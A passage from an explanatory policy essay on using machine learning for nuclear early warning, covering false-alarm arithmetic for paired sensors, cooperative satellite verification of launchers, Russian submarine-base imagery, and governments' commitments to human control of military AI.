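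Real sensors gain less than this because some objects, such as tanker trucks and decoys with radar reflectors, fool both. Suppose such objects set off both satellites on 0.5 per cent of ordinary days, a quarter of each satellite's false alarms. The pair then gives a false alarm on about 0.52 per cent of ordinary days, which is 13 times the rate for fully independent sensors but still well below a single satellite's 2 per cent. If real dispersals happen on one day in 1,000, an alarm from this pair has about a 13 per cent chance of being right, compared with 67 per cent for fully independent sensors and 4 per cent for a single one. The satellites' misses can also overlap, for instance when launchers stay in a tunnel, and this overlap raises the pair's overall detection rate somewhat above 81 per cent.

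The United States uses two physical kinds of sensor for tactical warning, an arrangement called dual phenomenology. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) describes how satellites detect a launch within seconds and radars independently track the missiles once they rise over the horizon. A rocket's heat and its radar echo are very different signals, and few harmless things produce both. By contrast, a camera and a radar observing a vehicle on a forest road both detect the same shape. No public document shows that any country requires a second kind of sensor before it acts on a strategic warning, where the wait could be hours.

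A quicker check is to have several programs vote, which takes seconds. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, call this a "multi-model rule" and suggest it for early warning. Voting would catch a mistake that only one program makes. But if three programs trained on much the same pictures examine the same hazy photograph, they could easily all mistake timber trucks for launchers.

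### Judgement, error rates and tests

No sensor can show why launchers have left their base. One safeguard is to require a named official to sign a separate judgement of the adversary's intent, including the most plausible harmless explanation, before an alert level changes. This is meant to identify exercises that look like preparation for war. Petrov reasoned similarly in 1983, when he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew, as Chatham House notes, that the satellite system was new and relatively untested.

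Writing such a judgement might take an hour. An official whose name is on it may also be afraid to dismiss a warning, or may explain away a real attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, lists "auditable lines of accountability" among its policy options for the US government on AI in nuclear decisions. The government has not announced such a rule for launcher reports.

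An agency that has measured its error rates beforehand can state them in a crisis without losing time. It might report that the same search produces about twenty false detections on a quiet day, which would stop a reader from treating a score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent probability. Agencies have a reason to keep these figures secret, since they would help an adversary to hide, but they can still share them with the president. NGA's model cards are a partial step in this direction.

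Participants at the roundtable described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants tests for false alarms, deliberate manipulation and gradual loss of accuracy. It also wants people and software tested together in realistic conditions. Testing them together matters because a better detector can lead analysts to check less, so the detector's error rate may be a poor guide to how many mistakes reach a commander.

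An agency can also run its warning software on past periods in which nobody was preparing an attack, and on past exercises. This would expose a short baseline, a missing season or a rule that counts one image three times. Passing the test proves less than it seems to. If a program gives no false alarm in 300 quiet days, its true rate could still be 1 per cent a day, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent,

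and at that rate it would give three or four false alarms a year. Exercises are rarer, so the evidence from them is weaker still. A program that correctly ignored five exercises out of five might be wrong about 45 per cent of them in the long run, since 0.55⁵ is also about 5 per cent.

These tests take no time in a crisis, but they can lead to missed warnings. If engineers adjust a program until no exercise sets off an alarm, it may also miss an attack that begins as an exercise, which is how Soviet planners expected NATO to start a war.

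No agency has published a test of this kind on launcher software. The European Leadership Network's *From risk to reduction* presents Julia Berghofer's proposal for regular "fail-safe" reviews, in which nuclear-armed states would examine the safety, security and reliability of their nuclear systems. Those reviews would be a good place to test warning software, if governments counted an intelligence agency's image analysis as part of those systems.

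### Steps a government can undo, and a call to the other side

A reversible first step limits the damage from an error while somebody looks for it. A's leaders could have sent crews to the bombers at ten o'clock and kept the engines off until the new image arrived at 13:20. The bombers would have been less safe in the meantime, and an adversary who knew about the pause could try to strike during it.

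The closest existing practice is to raise a watch condition, which increases surveillance, before raising the readiness of the forces, though this is more a habit than a binding rule. One panellist at the roundtable argued that delay can itself be calming, because diplomacy and other human contacts move slowly. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts this with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, which treats adopting AI as a race.

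A direct call to the adversary can catch mistakes about both its movements and its motives. The call takes only minutes, but it reveals something about what the caller's satellites can see. A denial alone is weak evidence. Suppose A puts the chance of an attack by B at 5 per cent, and B would always deny planning one if innocent and would deny it 95 per cent of the time if guilty. B's denial then lowers A's estimate only to 4.8 per cent.

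An offer that A can check is much better evidence. Suppose B agrees to open its garage doors for the next satellite pass. If an innocent B would agree to this 60 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 5 per cent, agreement lowers A's estimate of the chance of an attack from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, even before the satellite arrives. A refusal would be much weaker evidence, because a frightened but innocent B might also refuse.

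### Launchers that states would show on purpose

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an arms control agreement based on this kind of openness. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, relied partly on inspectors who visited bases. Russia no longer wants to admit them, so Morić and Korda propose "cooperative technical means", in which each side would help the other inspect by satellite.

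Under their plan, the United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and agree not to interfere with each other's satellites. Russia would mark its mobile launchers with a code or a simple sign for each base, and leave the launchers in the open for passing satellites to see at agreed times, on request or continuously. Crews could cover or remove the markings when launchers went on patrol. Radar satellites would watch bomber airfields in all weather, and software would count the aircraft. When the sky cleared, sharper cameras would read codes painted on the bombers.

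Morić and Korda designed this to verify limits, but it would also improve the baselines used for warning. Analysts now have to infer from closed garage doors how many launchers are at a base. They would instead have a confirmed count to compare with the detector's. If Russia displayed twelve launchers and the software marked ten of them, the agency would know that the software's recall in that image was 83 per cent. Over several years the agency would collect correctly labelled pictures of launchers in snow, summer light and haze, and learn how many are usually away from each base.

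The improvement would be greatest for launchers parked openly at known bases, which are already the easiest to find. A detector trained on those displays could still do badly at finding launchers in a forest. Notice of exercises would help explain why launchers are absent, but New START never required notice for routine dispersals of mobile launchers.

A country that worries about losing its missiles also has good reason to refuse. Pictures that help an adversary avoid false alarms would also help it train software to find launchers. China, which Morić and Korda hope might eventually join, is especially worried about this. Morić and Korda answer that a state would control what it showed and that there are limits to what satellites can see. Removing the markings on patrol would keep an adversary from identifying individual launchers but would not change what a launcher looks like.

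In a crisis, B might stop displaying its launchers for fear of an attack, and A's analysts would then treat the missed display as a warning sign. An agreement could reduce this risk by allowing each side a few unexplained pauses, though a pause would still look worrying during a border war.

The plan could also help monitor warheads, which matter more than launchers for judging whether an attack is near. Software can compare two radar passes precisely enough to find where the ground was disturbed between them. Morić and Korda show vehicle tracks found this way near a Russian base at Yelnya before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They suggest laying compacted sand or metal chains on the roads to warhead stores so that trucks leave clearer traces. They also suggest putting concrete blocks in front of the bunkers so that removing a weapon takes longer and needs heavy equipment. Snow or rain between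 the passes can also change the ground and cause false alarms.

Morić and Korda accept that satellites could not catch small-scale cheating or tell a real warhead from a dummy. They would instead look for inconsistencies over a long period. A US government assessment supports them. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the government judged with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits.

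No government has adopted the plan. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that nuclear-armed states are responding to growing dangers by investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

### Russian submarine bases in 2022 and 2023

Satellites can sometimes calm a crisis without anyone's cooperation. In *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, Withorne used public satellite images of Gadzhiyevo, home port of the missile submarines in Russia's Northern Fleet, to judge how serious Russia's nuclear threats were during the war in Ukraine.

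| Date | What was happening | Missile submarines in port |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2022 | The day before Russia's full-scale invasion | 5 of the 7 then operational |
| 26 February 2022 | The third day of the invasion | Probably 2 |
| 24 October 2022 | A scare over a radioactive "dirty bomb", and a nuclear exercise | 1 or 2 |
| March 2023 | New nuclear threats | 3 or 4, a normal number |

Withorne argues that the empty berths made the 2022 threats more credible and that the normal picture in March 2023 helped to discredit later threats. She identified the submarines herself from coarse images, but expects machine learning to strengthen this kind of public fact-checking.

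The March 2023 images were useful evidence against the fear that Russia was sending its submarines to sea for a nuclear war. The October images are harder to interpret, because an exercise would empty the port whether or not the threats were serious. No nuclear attack followed in any of the four cases, so they can't show how often the port would be full before one.

They also show how an image can reassure people wrongly. The port was fuller than usual on 23 February, and anyone who took that as a sign of general calm would have been badly mistaken, because Russia invaded Ukraine the next morning. Withorne was judging nuclear threats, not forecasting invasions, but submarines are a limited guide even to nuclear threats. Many people feared that Russia would use a short-range nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Morić and Korda cite estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 such weapons. Russia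 says it keeps them in central storage, but outsiders cannot verify this.

How much a quiet image should reassure anyone depends on how often real preparations would show up. When a sensor reports nothing, the odds of an attack should change by a factor of

(1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

If a sensor has 90 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, a clear result cuts the odds that preparations are under way about tenfold. If the adversary can hide half of its preparations, recall falls to 50 per cent and a clear result only halves the odds. Requiring two sensors to agree before raising an alarm also makes a clear result less informative. Recall is then 81 per cent in the ideal case, so the absence of an alarm cuts the odds only about fivefold. Analysts who use such a rule should check what each sensor found separately before they report that all is quiet.

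### Software that looks for a false alarm

The broader case that machine learning lowers nuclear risk is that checking more data faster should expose mistakes before anyone acts on them. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Many expected more sensors and better software to make warnings more reliable, and some also expected deeper insight into an adversary's intentions. These are opinions, and the study gives no measured error rates. Shaw and colleagues also concede that developers would need artificial data, which one interviewee urged treating with great care.

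Sankaran argues that automation already relieves leaders of some of the information overload in a crisis, but not of the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake. He proposes an algorithm that could generate arguments that an alarm is false. It would assess the alarm from several perspectives, not only the technical one, and would learn from earlier false alarms.

There are very few serious false alarms to learn from, and a program that labeled every nuclear alarm false would have been right every time so far. Developers would therefore have to show that the software gave different advice in simulated attacks, which again raises the problem of making those simulations realistic.

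The idea seems more promising for strategic warning, where there is time to check what the software suggests. In the invented crisis, the software could have listed timber trucks as a possible explanation and prompted an analyst to look for tyre tracks outside the garages. If that suggestion had been wrong, A would have lost only a few minutes. The greater danger is that leaders who badly want to avoid a war will accept a harmless explanation without checking it. An adversary who studied the software could also set up a harmless explanation for it to find.

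Chatham House bases its case for AI on giving leaders longer to decide, but warns that there is little data from nuclear crises, so software trained on other crises could miss or misread the signs. Earlier warnings will also be false more often because they rest on weaker evidence. The extra time helps if leaders use it to get another image or make a telephone call, but it gives the adversary longer to become alarmed if they use it to disperse their own forces.

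The Federation of American Scientists counts sorting satellite images and detecting anomalies among the lower-risk uses of AI. It recommends "firebreaks", which would keep a tool out of more sensitive decisions until it has passed new tests and received new approval. This is sensible, but a tool that detects missile launchers can influence an alert decision even if its official role stays the same, so a firebreak would have to cover where the output goes as well as what the software does.

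People are more doubtful about language models. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* cites experts who warn that these models are still "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. That objection applies more to software that writes assessments than to a detector that marks objects in photographs.

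### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made a public statement about human control. The table gives their wording, taken from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), with a judgement on whether each statement also covers intelligence.

| State | Public wording | Does it cover intelligence assessments? |
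|---|---|---|
| United States (2026) | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" presidential decisions on nuclear use | Arguably |
| Britain and France (2022) | Human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions | Arguably |
| Pakistan (2024) | Endorsed a summit document with the same phrase | Arguably |
| Russia (2026) | Human judgement has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
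| India (2026) | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" stay under human control | Perhaps alert decisions, but not the intelligence behind them |
| China (2024 and 2025) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and over weapons systems | No |

The American wording of May 2026 is in one way broader than the 2022 text, since it is not limited to "critical" actions. But the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop describes an operator who selects and authorises targets for a weapon, which doesn't fit an analyst deciding whether a truck is a launcher. Congress's defence law for 2025 sets a narrower principle that protects human action only in carrying out the president's decisions.

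International texts also have limited reach. According to SIPRI (2026), China and India have not endorsed the US-promoted 2023 Political Declaration on military AI or the declarations from the summits on responsible military AI. One of those summits produced the document that Pakistan endorsed. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice.

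The United States and China went somewhat further in the autumn of 2026. After President Xi visited Washington in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification. She compares them to the voluntary measures the Cold War rivals used to try to reduce misunderstandings.

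The incident channel could help with a false launcher report, but probably only after the error is discovered. At ten o'clock, A's leaders didn't know their software had made a mistake, so they had no AI incident to report. At 13:20 they could have used such a channel to tell B that the dispersal was an error and that the bombers were on their way home. They would have had to admit an embarrassing failure to an adversary during a crisis, which is easier if both sides have already agreed that such calls are normal.

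In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met again, this time in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him more fully, as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

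Even a strict version of that agreement would not have changed the hypothetical crisis, because people made every decision in it. As of December 2026, no public commitment sets an error rate for the intelligence behind an alert, requires a second sensor, or specifies how carefully an analyst must check a machine's finding.

Governments would also struggle to verify such a commitment. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that nothing comparable exists for AI systems. Satellites can count the launchers a state displays, but a foreign government cannot see how long an analyst spent examining a photograph.
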